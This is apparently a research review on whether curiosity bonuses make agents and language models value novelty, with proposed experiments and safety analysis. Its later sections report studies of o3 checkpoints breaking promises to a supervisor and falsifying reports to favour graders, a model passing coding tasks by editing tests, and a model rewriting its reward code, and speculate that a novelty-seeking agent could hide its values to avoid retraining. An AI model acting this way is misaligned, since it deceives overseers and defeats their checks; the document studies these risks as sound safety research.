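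*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later paper by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), located the plan in particular channels of the network. High activation on a square in one of these channels means that a box or the agent will move from there in a certain direction. The network extends the planned paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and cuts them back when they run into an obstacle. When the researchers stopped 59 such channels from carrying information from one step to the next, the agent's success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%.

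The maze network studied by Mini and colleagues provides similar evidence about a goal. In one layer with 128 channels, they found 11 that track the position of the cheese. They replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely action at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself sent the agent there more reliably, so other parts of the network must track its position too.

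### What to look for in a curious agent

To get a matching result for novelty, researchers would first train a probe to predict, for each exit, whether the agent has already seen what lies beyond it. The probe would have to be more accurate than one given only the current image and the agent's last few moves. This matters because a network that follows the clockwise rule stores the last corridor it entered. In an undisturbed episode, that corridor and the step number are enough to work out which corridors the agent hasn't visited, so the probe would seem to find a record of visited places even though the network has none. After a tour or an accidental detour, the last corridor and the step number no longer reveal which corridors remain unvisited.

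The next step is to edit the agent's record of what it has seen. If the experimenter changes a familiar corridor from "seen" to "unseen", an agent that values novelty should go back in, even if it has to cross several rooms. If the experimenter changes an unexplored corridor to "seen", the agent should pass it by. This is a cleaner devaluation than the window because the image doesn't change and no strange object appears. The experimenter would also need to show that random edits of the same size don't have this effect, and that the agent isn't behaving as if a wall blocked the corridor. An agent that uses its record only for navigation, like the blind agents of Wijmans and colleagues, might change its route after such an edit but shouldn't be drawn to places marked as unseen.

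A further edit could help explain why an agent failed the window test. Schulz and Scheuber propose silencing the pathway that links a cue directly to a response. If the agent ignores what the window showed until the experimenter silences its direct response to doors, a habit was overriding its interest in novelty. If it still ignores the window afterward, it probably had no such interest, provided it remembers what it saw. The method works only in a network where this pathway is separate enough to silence on its own.

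Work on the attention of curiosity-trained agents hasn't yet tried to decode novelty from their networks or edit those networks. Pandey (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, trained five kinds of agent on ten levels of CoinRun and mapped which parts of the image influenced their outputs. The maps covered 37.6% of the image for an agent with Pathak's bonus and 33.0% for one with random network distillation, against 31.5% and 28.1% for two agents without a bonus. Such maps show where in the current image the network gets useful information, but not whether it compares the image with the past. Pandey also reports that curiosity-trained agents have better-structured representations, but that analysis used a separate network trained on the frames each agent had collected, so it describes what the agents saw more than what their policies had learned.

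### An experiment that could decide

Suppose researchers train 20 agents with memory, and the only reward is a bonus the first time an agent sees each place in an episode. The agents never receive the bonus as an input, so they cannot follow it as a signal, and without task reward, exploration serves no other goal. Three explanations remain: the agents value novelty, they pursue correlates of novelty such as doors, or they explore out of habit.

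Ten of the agents train in mazes where almost every unused door leads to new space, as in ordinary houses. The other ten train in mazes where half the doors lead back to rooms the agent has seen, and half the new rooms have no door. All the mazes contain windows onto sealed rooms. The researchers save a copy of each agent a tenth of the way through training and another at the end, to look for an effect of overtraining.

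Each frozen copy then faces 400 junctions with two exits, A and B, and runs twice at each one. In one run a window shows it what lies beyond B, and in the other what lies beyond A. Its newness score is

$$N = P(\text{enters A} \mid \text{A unseen, B seen}) - P(\text{enters A} \mid \text{A seen, B unseen})$$

The score already includes a comparison with a baseline, because an agent that wanders blindly or always turns right scores 0. The researchers measure the score once with doors at both exits and once with a door only at the exit the agent has seen. They then add the barrier, the tile and the memory edit.

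| Test | Values novelty | Pursues doors | Has exploratory habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $N$, doors at both exits | Near 1 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| $N$, door only at the seen exit | Near 1 | Near −1 | Near −1 if doors are the cue, otherwise near 0 |
| Barrier in front of a door, with a way round | Goes round if the space beyond is unseen | Goes round either way | Doesn't look for a way round |
| Tile that opens a panel | Used more for unseen space | Used equally | Used equally or not at all |
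| Edit from "seen" to "unseen" | Goes back to explore | No change | No change |

With 400 runs in each condition, the standard error of $N$ is at most about 0.035, so a score of 0.1 would be hard to attribute to chance. But many runs of one agent are weak evidence of what such training usually produces, so the main comparison is between groups of ten agents.

The researchers should set their criteria in advance. They might conclude that an agent values novelty within the episode if $N$ is above 0.5 in both door conditions, the agent uses the tile more for unseen space, and it goes back to explore after the memory edit. An $N$ below 0.1 would count against valuing novelty only if a probe showed that the agent remembered what was behind the window. These cut-offs are arbitrary, and many agents could fall between them, with some interest in novelty and many habits.

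If selection works as Mallen and Shlegeris describe, the agents trained with unreliable doors should score higher than those trained with reliable ones. If only the unreliable-door group scores high, the lasting effect of a curiosity bonus depends heavily on the mazes used in training. If both groups score near 0 and the probes still find an accurate record of visited places, the agents track novelty without valuing it. If the early copies score higher than the final ones, that would be the first sign that overtraining can turn exploration into habit in a network.

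An easier first step would be to run the window test on the drone from *Remember to be Curious*, whose weights are public. Because it trained in ordinary houses, a high score would be more surprising than a low one and much harder to explain by habit.

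## What language models add

Most of the agents described so far began reinforcement learning with random weights, so they started with no concept of a door, a reward or curiosity. A language model first learns to predict a large amount of text, in which scientists follow up odd results, children get bored and AI researchers discuss what their systems are rewarded for. If it then trains with a curiosity bonus, the updates can strengthen reasoning that the model already produces, such as "I haven't tried this yet", instead of building it from nothing.

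This head start could matter a lot. In the earlier example based on *Physics of RL*, a general motive that initially guides 10% of runs instead of 1% would need about 6 training mazes instead of 60 to overtake local routines. It's unclear how often a language model acts on expected novelty before reinforcement learning, but it probably does so much more often than a random network.

Pretraining also makes the rival explanations more plausible. A pretrained model may already think about reward, as Turner came to acknowledge. It also has the idea that information helps with reaching goals, so its exploration could easily be instrumental. But memory is less of an obstacle than it was for maze agents. The record of the episode so far normally stays in the model's context, the text it can read at once, so the model can usually work out what it has already tried.

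A language model can have the concept of curiosity without behaving curiously. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions to the tasks in the environments of language-model agents, using three benchmarks. Even with the settings that made agents most likely to follow up on the solutions they discovered, the agents ignored them in most trials. A model's ability to write about curiosity is therefore weak evidence of how it explores.

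### Bonuses for unusual text

*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists more than a dozen recent methods for making language models explore during reinforcement learning. Many reward the model for unusual text. When a model writes an answer, the state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word).

One such method carries the forward-model error of Pathak and colleagues over to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that kind of training, a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model trains on its scores. This usually makes the answers more alike. To counter it, Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a small network to predict how the next token would change a compressed description of the text, and paid a bonus for its mistakes:

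$$r_t^{\text{bonus}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_t \text{ is the model's most likely token} \\ \tfrac{1}{2}\big\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1})\big\| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They then had the models write ten answers to each of 2,000 prompts and measured how much the ten differed. For a small model that summarised online posts, the share of distinct word sequences was 0.21 without the bonus and 0.28 with it, and the reward model's score was slightly higher with the bonus. The share had been 0.40 before training on human feedback, so the bonus prevented a little over a third of the loss. A larger model in the same family gained much less, from 0.12 to 0.14.

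Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried visit counts on a model that solves maths problems. They sorted its answers into groups by an automatic summary of their content and counted how often each group came up. Most answers fell into the same few groups, so the counts could hardly tell them apart. They turned instead to the model's own probabilities. For an answer $o$ of $T$ tokens to a question $q$, the bonus is the average surprise per token:

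$$B_{\text{actor}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q)$$

The exponential of this number is called the perplexity of the answer. To stop the model from writing nonsense for the bonus, Dai and colleagues capped it at a fraction of the task reward $r$:

$$\tilde r = r + \omega \min\!\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\ \alpha B_{\text{actor}}\right)$$

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, $\omega$ and $\alpha$ are 1, and $\kappa$ is 3. An answer whose tokens each had a probability of 0.9 gets a bonus of 0.11, and one whose tokens each had a probability of 0.8 gets 0.22. If both are correct, they earn 1.11 and 1.22, so training favours the less expected one. If both are wrong, they earn −0.89 and −0.78, so training penalises the more confident mistake more heavily.

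Their other bonus uses a critic with $K$ separate outputs, each trained on a different random part of the data. The bonus is the standard deviation of the $K$ value estimates:

$$B_{\text{critic}} = \text{std}\big(V_1, \dots, V_K\big)$$

The critic's outputs are similar for kinds of text it has seen often and differ more for rarer ones. Dai and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this difference behaves like a count-based bonus, and in their experiments it shrank steadily during training. The perplexity bonus raised average accuracy on four maths benchmarks from 48.2% to 50.6%. With a different learning algorithm, a critic with 16 outputs raised it from 46.5% to 48.6%.

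The two bonuses give the model different chances to learn what novelty is. Disagreement is a lifelong bonus computed by the training code, so the policy can't recompute it once training ends. Perplexity comes from the policy's own output probabilities, so the policy has the information to compute it. But an answer stops being surprising once the model gives it often, and the simplest way to keep earning the bonus is to spread probability over more answers. A model that has learned to do this varies its text by sampling at random, without having to check whether an answer is new. It would vary its answers just as much if it had already given all of them.

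A bonus can also measure novelty against a fixed reference. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) rewards correct answers for being surprising to a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The frozen copy keeps the target stable, but an unusual turn of reasoning then counts as equally new every time it appears, so a model can earn the bonus by acquiring a fixed set of unusual habits. *ExTra* (2026) instead measures the distance between sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise what a text means.

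### Is this curiosity at all?

Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose work in 1991 started the field, co-wrote a critique of these methods, *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026). It argues that a bonus like perplexity measures the model's own output, not its environment, so a model can produce varied text without finding anything out. Under the paper's definition, an agent is curious only if it predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions during the episode, chooses actions for what it expects to learn, and keeps what it learned after the original observations have left its context. The paper argues that, by this standard, most current language-model agents only sample at random from what they already know.

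An agent could value novelty without meeting all of these conditions, since it might seek out new things without getting better at predicting them. But the criticism raises a problem for any test. A pretrained model knows a great deal before the episode begins, so an experimenter can easily mistake knowledge from pretraining for something the model learned by exploring.

Amayuelas and colleagues also suggest a behavioural test. Among actions that are about equally useful for the task, a curious agent should prefer the more informative one, and this preference should disappear when the experimenter switches off the agent's curiosity signal. The test shows whether the signal currently affects the agent's choices, but it can't distinguish an agent that values novelty from one with exploratory habits, because the preference would persist in both after the signal is switched off.

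### Bonuses for what an agent finds

Language models that act over many steps, for example by searching documents or using a website, can earn a bonus for what they observe instead of how they word their output. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained an agent that answers questions by retrieving paragraphs. The agent received an extra 0.1 reward if no other attempt in the same training batch had retrieved the same set of paragraphs. It couldn't see the other attempts, so like the memoryless agent at the three corridors, it could do no better than vary its choices at random. An agent trained with only task reward learned to solve more new problems than the one with the bonus, but a hardware conflict had ended the bonus agent's training after 700 of its 1,000 steps.

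Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, use a signal that the agent can track. If $s_t$ is the set of observations so far in the episode and $o_{t+1}$ is the next one, then

$$r_t^{\text{bonus}} = \begin{cases} -\delta & \text{if } o_{t+1} \in s_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\delta$ is a positive constant. They tested it on simulated household tasks and online shopping. In the household tasks, any impossible action, such as opening a fridge from the next room, returns the same error message. From the second error onward, each one therefore costs the agent $\delta$, whichever action caused it. Dupty and colleagues report higher success rates than recent methods and far fewer invalid and repeated actions.

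Of the signals used on language models, this one comes closest to meeting the conditions for learning to value novelty. It is episodic, and the agent's context can hold the observations the signal depends on. But the signal only penalizes repetition. An agent receives no penalty for finishing the task at once, without looking at anything it doesn't need, so it could learn to avoid repeating itself without learning to value novelty.

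### When the bonus stops

Two of these projects continued training after removing the bonus. Dai and colleagues compared several ways of reducing the weight of the perplexity bonus over 300 training steps. Keeping the weight high and then abruptly removing the bonus worked best, with an average accuracy of 50.6%, compared with 48.2% both for keeping the bonus throughout and for never having one. The randomness of the model's choices also stabilized after the bonus was removed, but kept fluctuating when the bonus stayed. Dai and colleagues measured accuracy, randomness and how well the model's confidence matched its correctness, but not whether the model still preferred unfamiliar approaches.

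Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, separate the model that gets the bonus from the one that developers would deploy. An "explorer" trains on maths problems with random network distillation applied to its own internal activations $h_\ell$:

$$r^{\text{bonus}} = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L}\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,\big\|\hat f_\ell(h_\ell) - f_\ell(h_\ell)\big\|$$

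Here $\hat f_\ell$ and $f_\ell$ are the trained and frozen networks for layer $\ell$, $L$ is a set of layers and $d$ is the size of the networks' output. Only correct answers earn the bonus, because when all answers could earn it, the explorer could increase its reward with novel nonsense. A second model, the "student", learns to imitate up to 500 of the explorer's correct answers, taking the shortest for each problem. The student then trains with reward for correctness alone, and the cycle repeats several times.

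Although the student never receives a bonus, by the fourth round its solutions varied in meaning almost as much as the explorers'. Its wording became less varied. For the smallest model tested, the student solved 83% of the problems at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 74% for a model that received the novelty bonus directly. The direct bonus also lowered that model's scores on general knowledge and reasoning below their starting level.

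The student acquired its variety by imitation, even though the way that variety lasted through training without a bonus resembles persistence. It could have learned more solution methods without learning to choose a method because it was untried. The short answers it copied probably contained few examples of the explorer rejecting a familiar approach for a new one. Punjwani and Goldblum could test for this tendency by showing the student some of its own earlier solutions to a problem and seeing whether it switched to a different method. None of the studies above included such a test after the bonus had stopped.

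### Curiosity learned from success

Language models can also learn to investigate without any curiosity bonus. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used ten kinds of task that require gathering information over several turns, including twenty questions, Battleship, Wordle and murder mysteries. They had a language model with 8 billion parameters attempt each task, usually 20 times. They then trained it to imitate its successful attempts, and to prefer the best attempt at each task, the one that succeeded in the fewest turns, over a randomly chosen worse one.

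After training on about 22,500 attempts, the model's average success rate across the ten kinds of task rose by 47% in relative terms. Some of what it learned carried over to kinds of task it hadn't trained on. In one test, the model had 20 tries to find which of several options gave the highest reward. Its success rate rose from 42% to 62% after training on only the other nine kinds of task. On the code-breaking game Mastermind, though, training on only the other kinds of task brought almost no improvement.

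Despite their paper's title, Tajwar and colleagues distinguish their aim from intrinsic motivation. They want the model to gather only the information a task requires. The training discourages extra questions asked out of interest, because each one adds a turn and makes the attempt less likely to count as the best. Rentschler and Roberts had already shown that small agents can learn to explore from task reward alone, and Tajwar and colleagues extend that result to varied tasks in ordinary language. Their work also provides a strong alternative explanation for curious behaviour in language models. A model that asks good questions in a game it has never played may well be asking them to win.

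### When a model pursues what it believes is rewarded

Language models provide clearer evidence that a training signal can become something a model pursues, but the signal is ordinary reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied models trained with reinforcement learning in a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. They asked how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work.

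Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because the model may disbelieve it or recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training, using a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. They wrote a description of a fictional world in which, for example, graders reward double quotation marks in computer code. Another language model broke the description into facts and expanded these into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and research papers. The model under study then trained on the documents as it would on ordinary text. The documents described what the graders wanted but never showed an AI acting on it, so the model couldn't copy the behaviour from them.

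A single belief was not enough. A model that learned that graders reward double quotation marks might infer that users like them too, and use them to please the users. The researchers therefore set two authorities against each other and trained two copies of the model. One copy learned that graders want double quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership wants single ones, and the other copy learned the reverse. Both copies then did the same coding tasks. If $R_1$ is how often the first copy uses double quotation marks, and $R_2$ is how often the second does, the measure is

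$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that the model favours the grader. The researchers tested the method on three models they had trained to please graders, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It identified the right authority in nearly every comparison, except that the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks.

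They then applied it to four successive checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. The model sided with the grader more often as the run went on. Its choices in conflicts between other authorities, such as users and EU law, changed little, so the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to the documents in general.

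In a more serious test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that graders reward finishing the task and leadership wants honesty. The other had learned that graders reward honesty and leadership wants the task finished.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing graders reward finishing | Broke the promise, believing graders reward honesty | $\Delta$ |
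|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it trained on any documents, so the belief that graders reward finishing didn't create the behaviour. The model mostly kept its promise once it believed that graders reward honesty, even though it also believed that leadership wanted the task finished. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could falsify a report to regulators.

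Training that rewarded cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on coding tasks that it learned to pass by editing the tests. On a neutral question of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the one that learned to cheat. In a second model, Kimi K2.5, the same kind of training raised the shift only from 2 points to 15.

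These results show that reinforcement learning can make a model's choices depend on what it believes is rewarded, without anyone designing it to. They don't show that the model is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because a model that breaks its promise still completes the task and so has not chosen to get reward without doing the task. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking whether it seeks reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, and their evidence that reward-seeking increased during training comes from a single run.

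Earlier work had found a more direct pursuit of reward in rare cases. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could cheat at, starting with flattering the user and moving on to falsifying a checklist. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model sometimes rewrote that code, in well under 1% of trials, even though it had never been trained to do so.

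Neither study tests curiosity, because the models earned reward for finishing tasks and passing tests, or for cheating at them, and never for finding something new. The o3 result makes it more plausible that a language model trained with a curiosity bonus would come to value the bonus signal, but it has no bearing on whether the model would value novelty when it expected no reward.

### Changing beliefs about novelty

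Højmark and colleagues point out that their method could measure other dispositions. To adapt it to curiosity, researchers could train a language-model agent to work with files on many simulated computers and give it a bonus for each text it reads for the first time in an episode. After training, they would remove the bonus and run two tests in which the agent can open files unrelated to its task.

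The first test changes what the agent believes about the bonus. One copy of the agent trains on documents in which graders reward opening unread files and users want familiar ones rechecked. Another trains on documents in which these preferences are swapped. The second test changes which file's contents are new to the agent. The agent encounters two files, A and B, that it has not opened. Earlier in the episode, it read an exact copy of A under another name, and it can see from a note that the two are identical. In a matching run, it read a copy of B instead. This test needs no training documents, because reading a file is an ordinary event that gives the agent little reason to suspect a test.

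| Explanation | Graders reward new files, or familiar ones | Agent has read a copy of A, or of B |
|---|---|---|
| It values the bonus signal | Follows the graders | Opens the unread file if it believes graders reward that |
| It values novelty | Opens new files either way | Opens the unread file |
| It values correlates of novelty | Opens files with the feature either way | No preference if both have the feature |
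| It explores as a means to another goal | Opens neither kind if it can tell they don't help | Opens neither |
| It has exploratory habits | No change | No change |

A maze agent that started from random weights got any interest in novelty from its training. A language model might have preferred unread files before it received any bonus, because it had learned from text how curious people behave. The researchers would therefore have to run both tests on a copy of the model that had the same training without the bonus, and attribute only the difference between the two models' results to the bonus.

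A negative result on the first test would be hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and even then their models often failed to recall the new beliefs during some tasks. If an agent opened the same files whatever the documents said about graders, it might not care about the bonus, or it might not have recalled the documents.

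## What each outcome would mean for safety

Suppose a company trains an inspection robot in simulated buildings with a curiosity bonus, then removes the bonus and uses the robot to find leaks in a chemical plant. In its first week, the robot looks into every room and finds several leaks. All five explanations of why it explores fit this behavior, but the problems that follow later depend on which explanation is correct.

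| Explanation | Likely failure | How visible it would be | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It values the bonus signal | Interferes with whatever produces the signal | In training, the bonus rises while coverage doesn't; rare tampering is hard to catch | Keeping the signal out of the agent's inputs and the code out of its reach |
| It values novelty | Goes on seeking new things at other people's expense | Low, until new places run out or conflict with the job | Other values that outweigh novelty, and limits on what the agent can do |
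| It values correlates of novelty | Pursues the wrong objects | High for doors, low for more abstract features | Training in which the feature and novelty often come apart |
| It explores as a means to another goal | Stops too soon or searches too far | Predictable if developers know the goal | A better goal and a limit on searching |
| It runs exploratory habits | Explores where exploring is dangerous | High, if testers think to present the cue | Dangerous cases in training, and barriers |

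These predictions follow from how each kind of agent would choose its actions. Nobody appears to have compared the five failures in curiosity-trained agents, so the plant example is only an illustration.

### Five ways for the robot to go wrong

If the robot valued the bonus signal, it would try to raise it by any means it had. In training it might stare at a flickering screen, and a more capable agent might rewrite the code that computes the bonus. Developers can catch the screen-watching by comparing the bonus with an independent measure, such as how much floor the robot has covered. Rare tampering is harder to catch, because an agent that tampers in one run out of 1,000 has about a 61% chance of completing 500 test runs without tampering. The risk is greatest for agents that keep training while they work, and close to zero for a policy that never receives the bonus and knows nothing about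 training.

A robot that valued novelty would be a good inspector until it had seen the whole plant. To find more novelty, it would then have to leave the plant or make something new happen, for instance by opening a valve. It could come into conflict with people without wanting to harm them, because most of the places and things that are new to it belong to others, and each discovery leaves fewer new things to find. A robot that cared only about what was new in the current episode would be easier to satisfy, since the same plant would be new again after each restart.

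Developers could look for this taste for novelty before it caused trouble by measuring how much reward the robot would give up to see something new. Suppose the robot can either check a pipe for a guaranteed reward of 1 or look into an unseen room, and has learned that such rooms never help with its job. If it picks the room half the time, seeing the room is worth about 1 to it. A rise in that value during training would be a warning.

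If the robot valued doors, it might spend hours going back and forth through one, and a supervisor would soon notice. A more abstract correlate of novelty could go unnoticed for longer. In training, the robot might often have seen something new after an object changed state, as when a box opened. If it came to value such changes, it would be attracted to valves and alarms. This kind of failure does happen, since Langosco and colleagues trained agents that kept collecting keys they had no use for, although those agents were trained on task reward. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few training levels helped a great deal, so modest changes to the training buildings might help here too.

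Exploration that serves another goal is only as safe as that goal. A robot that has to find one leak a day may stop after the first, but one that has to make sure there are no leaks anywhere may never finish, and may search lockers and the building next door. The amount of searching also grows with the stakes. The unexplored corridor in the earlier example had a 30% chance of saving 6 steps per trip, or 1.8 steps on average. An agent that expects to make 1,000 trips should be willing to take up to about 1,800 steps to find out whether the shortcut exists.

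A habit of going through unused doors works well in simulated buildings that have no gas-filled rooms. In the plant, a robot with this habit would enter a room regardless of what was inside. Testers can find the habit by showing the robot doors under many conditions, but they have to think of the right conditions. For example, a robot that behaves well at a hundred ordinary doors may still go through an emergency exit.

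### Are habits safer than values?

Habits may be safer because they don't involve planning. A robot that only has a habit of trying doors will stay outside if a lock stops it, whereas one that values novelty may find out where the guard keeps the key. If developers hide the cue that triggers a habit, the habit won't lead the agent to look for a substitute. A habit also gives the agent no reason to hide anything from its developers, but an agent that valued novelty would have a reason if it understood that retraining might remove this value.

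On the other hand, a robot acting from habit does not consider consequences. A robot that values novelty but also wants to avoid damage can weigh one against the other, and a credible warning can change what it decides. A warning won't change a habit unless the robot learned in training to respond to warnings. Developers can also find harmless ways to satisfy a value. If they show a novelty-seeking robot a photograph of a dangerous room, the room becomes less interesting to it, but a robot with a habit of using doors will still go in. A network may also contain hundreds of habits, and correcting one leaves the rest unchanged.

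Whether valuing novelty is more dangerous than a habit of exploring depends on how capable the agent is. A clumsy robot among dangerous machines is more likely to cause harm through a badly timed habit than through a plan. For an agent that could outwit its supervisors, valuing novelty is the greater danger, because every improvement in the agent's planning makes it better at getting novelty. Better planning adds much less to the danger of a habit, although a habit can do more damage if developers give the agent more powerful tools.

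### When a small reward takes over

An agent that likes keys a little can be harmful even if it likes the exit much more. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with a three-state example. In the common state, the agent gets a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$, so leaving takes $1/\epsilon$ steps on average. The agent then enters an instrumental state, which gives a reward of $-1$ and which it must pass through to reach the terminal goal. It can stay there or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward $M$ and sends it back to the common state.

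With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 100$, an agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the instrumental state and one at the goal each round. It earns 99 over 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. If the designers mistakenly reward the instrumental state with $M/20$, or 5, instead of −1, a full round earns 105 over 102 steps, or 1.03 per step, but staying in the instrumental state earns 5 on every step. An agent that maximizes this mistaken reward therefore stays there forever, earning −1 per step under the reward the designers intended, the worst possible average.

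Even a reward of 5 is far more than this failure requires. If $\hat r(1)$, $\hat r(2)$ and $\hat r(3)$ are the mistaken rewards for the common state, the instrumental state and the goal, the best policy under those rewards gets stuck whenever

$$\hat r(2) > \hat r(1) \quad\text{and}\quad \hat r(2) > \frac{\hat r(1) + \epsilon\,\hat r(3)}{1+\epsilon}$$

With the numbers above, the small reward only has to exceed 0.99, which is less than 1% of the reward at the goal. A smaller $\epsilon$ lowers the threshold further. The agent can't reach the goal often, however valuable it is, but it can collect the small reward all the time.

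The size of $M$ matters because of how the mistake arises. Marklund and colleagues study reward functions that partly confuse a state's reward $r$ with its value $V_*$, which measures the future reward that the state leads to under the best policy. Apart from rescaling, the mistaken reward is

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V_*$$

where $\beta$ is the degree of confusion. The instrumental state has a high value because the goal is one step away, and a larger $M$ makes that value higher. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 100$, a $\beta$ of about 2% is enough to trap the agent. With $M = 10$ it takes about 11%, and with $M = 100$ but $\epsilon = 0.1$ about 12%. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, has this effect once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

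The theorem covers only the three-state example, but the paper predicts the same problem wherever high-reward states are hard to revisit and some low-reward states leading to them are easy to revisit. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which an agent played Montezuma's Revenge with a reward function learned from data instead of the game's own points. The agent climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. Another example, a hypothetical one, is an AI that earns reward for taking steps towards shutting down, and so has a reason never to finish.

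A curiosity bonus introduces a different error, because it depends on how new a state is and not on where the state leads. But the condition for getting stuck is the same whatever the source of the extra reward, provided that the reward stays constant. A lifelong bonus shrinks instead. Suppose that only the instrumental state earns a bonus, and that the bonus is $10/\sqrt N$ on the $N$th visit. Another step there is worthwhile only if the bonus exceeds 1.99, which it does for the first 25 visits. A bonus of $100/\sqrt N$ stays above 1.99 for about 2,500 visits. Neither bonus matters over the infinitely long run that the theorem covers, but the larger one could distort a short training run.

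An episodic bonus that rewards each place once gives the agent no reason to stand still, but it can lead the agent to tour nearby rooms in every episode when the goal is far away. Random noise can keep a bonus high indefinitely, so an agent in front of a noisy television is in much the same position as one in the instrumental state.

The agent's learned values may also outlast the bonus. Repeated visits don't change a key, so an agent that valued keys could get stuck beside one long after the bonus was gone. An agent that valued novelty would leave as the place became familiar. In this respect, valuing novelty is safer than valuing things that accompanied it during training.

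### Evidence that a bonus can displace the task

Experiments have shown agents neglecting a task while they still receive a bonus. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) describes a small map with a goal at the top and dots scattered along a corridor at the bottom. The dots moved in every episode, so they kept producing a bonus from random network distillation. An agent trained on this bonus and the task reward reached the goal less often than one trained on the task reward alone. Across 61 Atari games, the bonus did not help on average. The agent with the bonus had a 0.49 probability of outscoring the agent without it.

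Their remedy is a constraint. The agent may pursue the bonus only if it also earns as much task reward as the best policy could:

$$\max_\pi J_{\text{task+bonus}}(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{\text{task}}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_{\text{task}}(\pi')$$

Here $J$ is the expected return of a policy. The best possible task return is unknown, so the algorithm trains a second policy on task reward alone and uses its return as the standard. When the policy with the bonus falls behind, the algorithm gives task reward more weight. With this method, the probability of outscoring the agent without a bonus was 0.65, compared with 0.57 for a bonus that shrank on a fixed schedule. In most games the weight on task reward grew during training. In a few, including Carnival, it fell, and the agent benefited from exploring more towards the end.

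A score can't show how an agent's behaviour has changed, so Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, mapped where agents spent their time in five MiniGrid environments, most of which an agent can learn without a bonus. They compared four conditions, with ten training runs of each: no bonus, a count bonus, Pathak's bonus and a bonus for making varied choices.

The clearest displacement occurred in an environment with four rooms and a randomly placed goal. All three bonuses lowered the average task reward, though the count bonus lowered it only slightly. None noticeably increased how much of the map the agents covered. Early in training, agents with Pathak's bonus stayed in the first rooms and seldom found the goal. In an empty room, agents with a bonus covered more ground, but mostly late in training, when they already knew a good route and no longer needed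 to explore.

The bonuses helped in other environments. In a small environment with a locked door, agents without a bonus failed in two of ten runs, while agents with the count bonus or Pathak's bonus always succeeded. In a larger version, only agents with the count bonus learned the task, and they did so in four of ten runs. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues conclude that the bonuses mostly brought the final policies closer to the best one. They also expect bonuses that shrink during training, such as the count bonus, to lead to the same final policy as no bonus if training lasts long enough.

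Generalized Reward Matching is a method that adjusts a bonus so that, in theory, the bonus can't change which policies are best. Applied to the count bonus, it raised the number of successes in the large locked-door environment from four to six, but it made agents in the four-rooms environment much worse at finding the goal. The guarantee is about the best policies, so it is little help in predicting how an agent will behave if its training stops before it learns one.

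These agents were all still receiving their bonuses, so any of the five explanations could account for their detours. The results are more direct evidence of what developers can detect, because a bonus that competes with a task shows up as a lower score or a longer route. A taste for novelty that didn't hurt performance in training would not show up in these measures.

### Switching curiosity off

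One proposal for reducing these risks is to use a curiosity drive early in training and switch it off later. An agent that knows nothing about the world can't work out that exploring will be useful, so it needs the drive to make it explore. Later it may not need it. An AI trying to invent a better solar cell can look for surprising results because it has learned that surprises lead to inventions. Leaving the drive on could even distract the AI, if it kept finding ever deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds.

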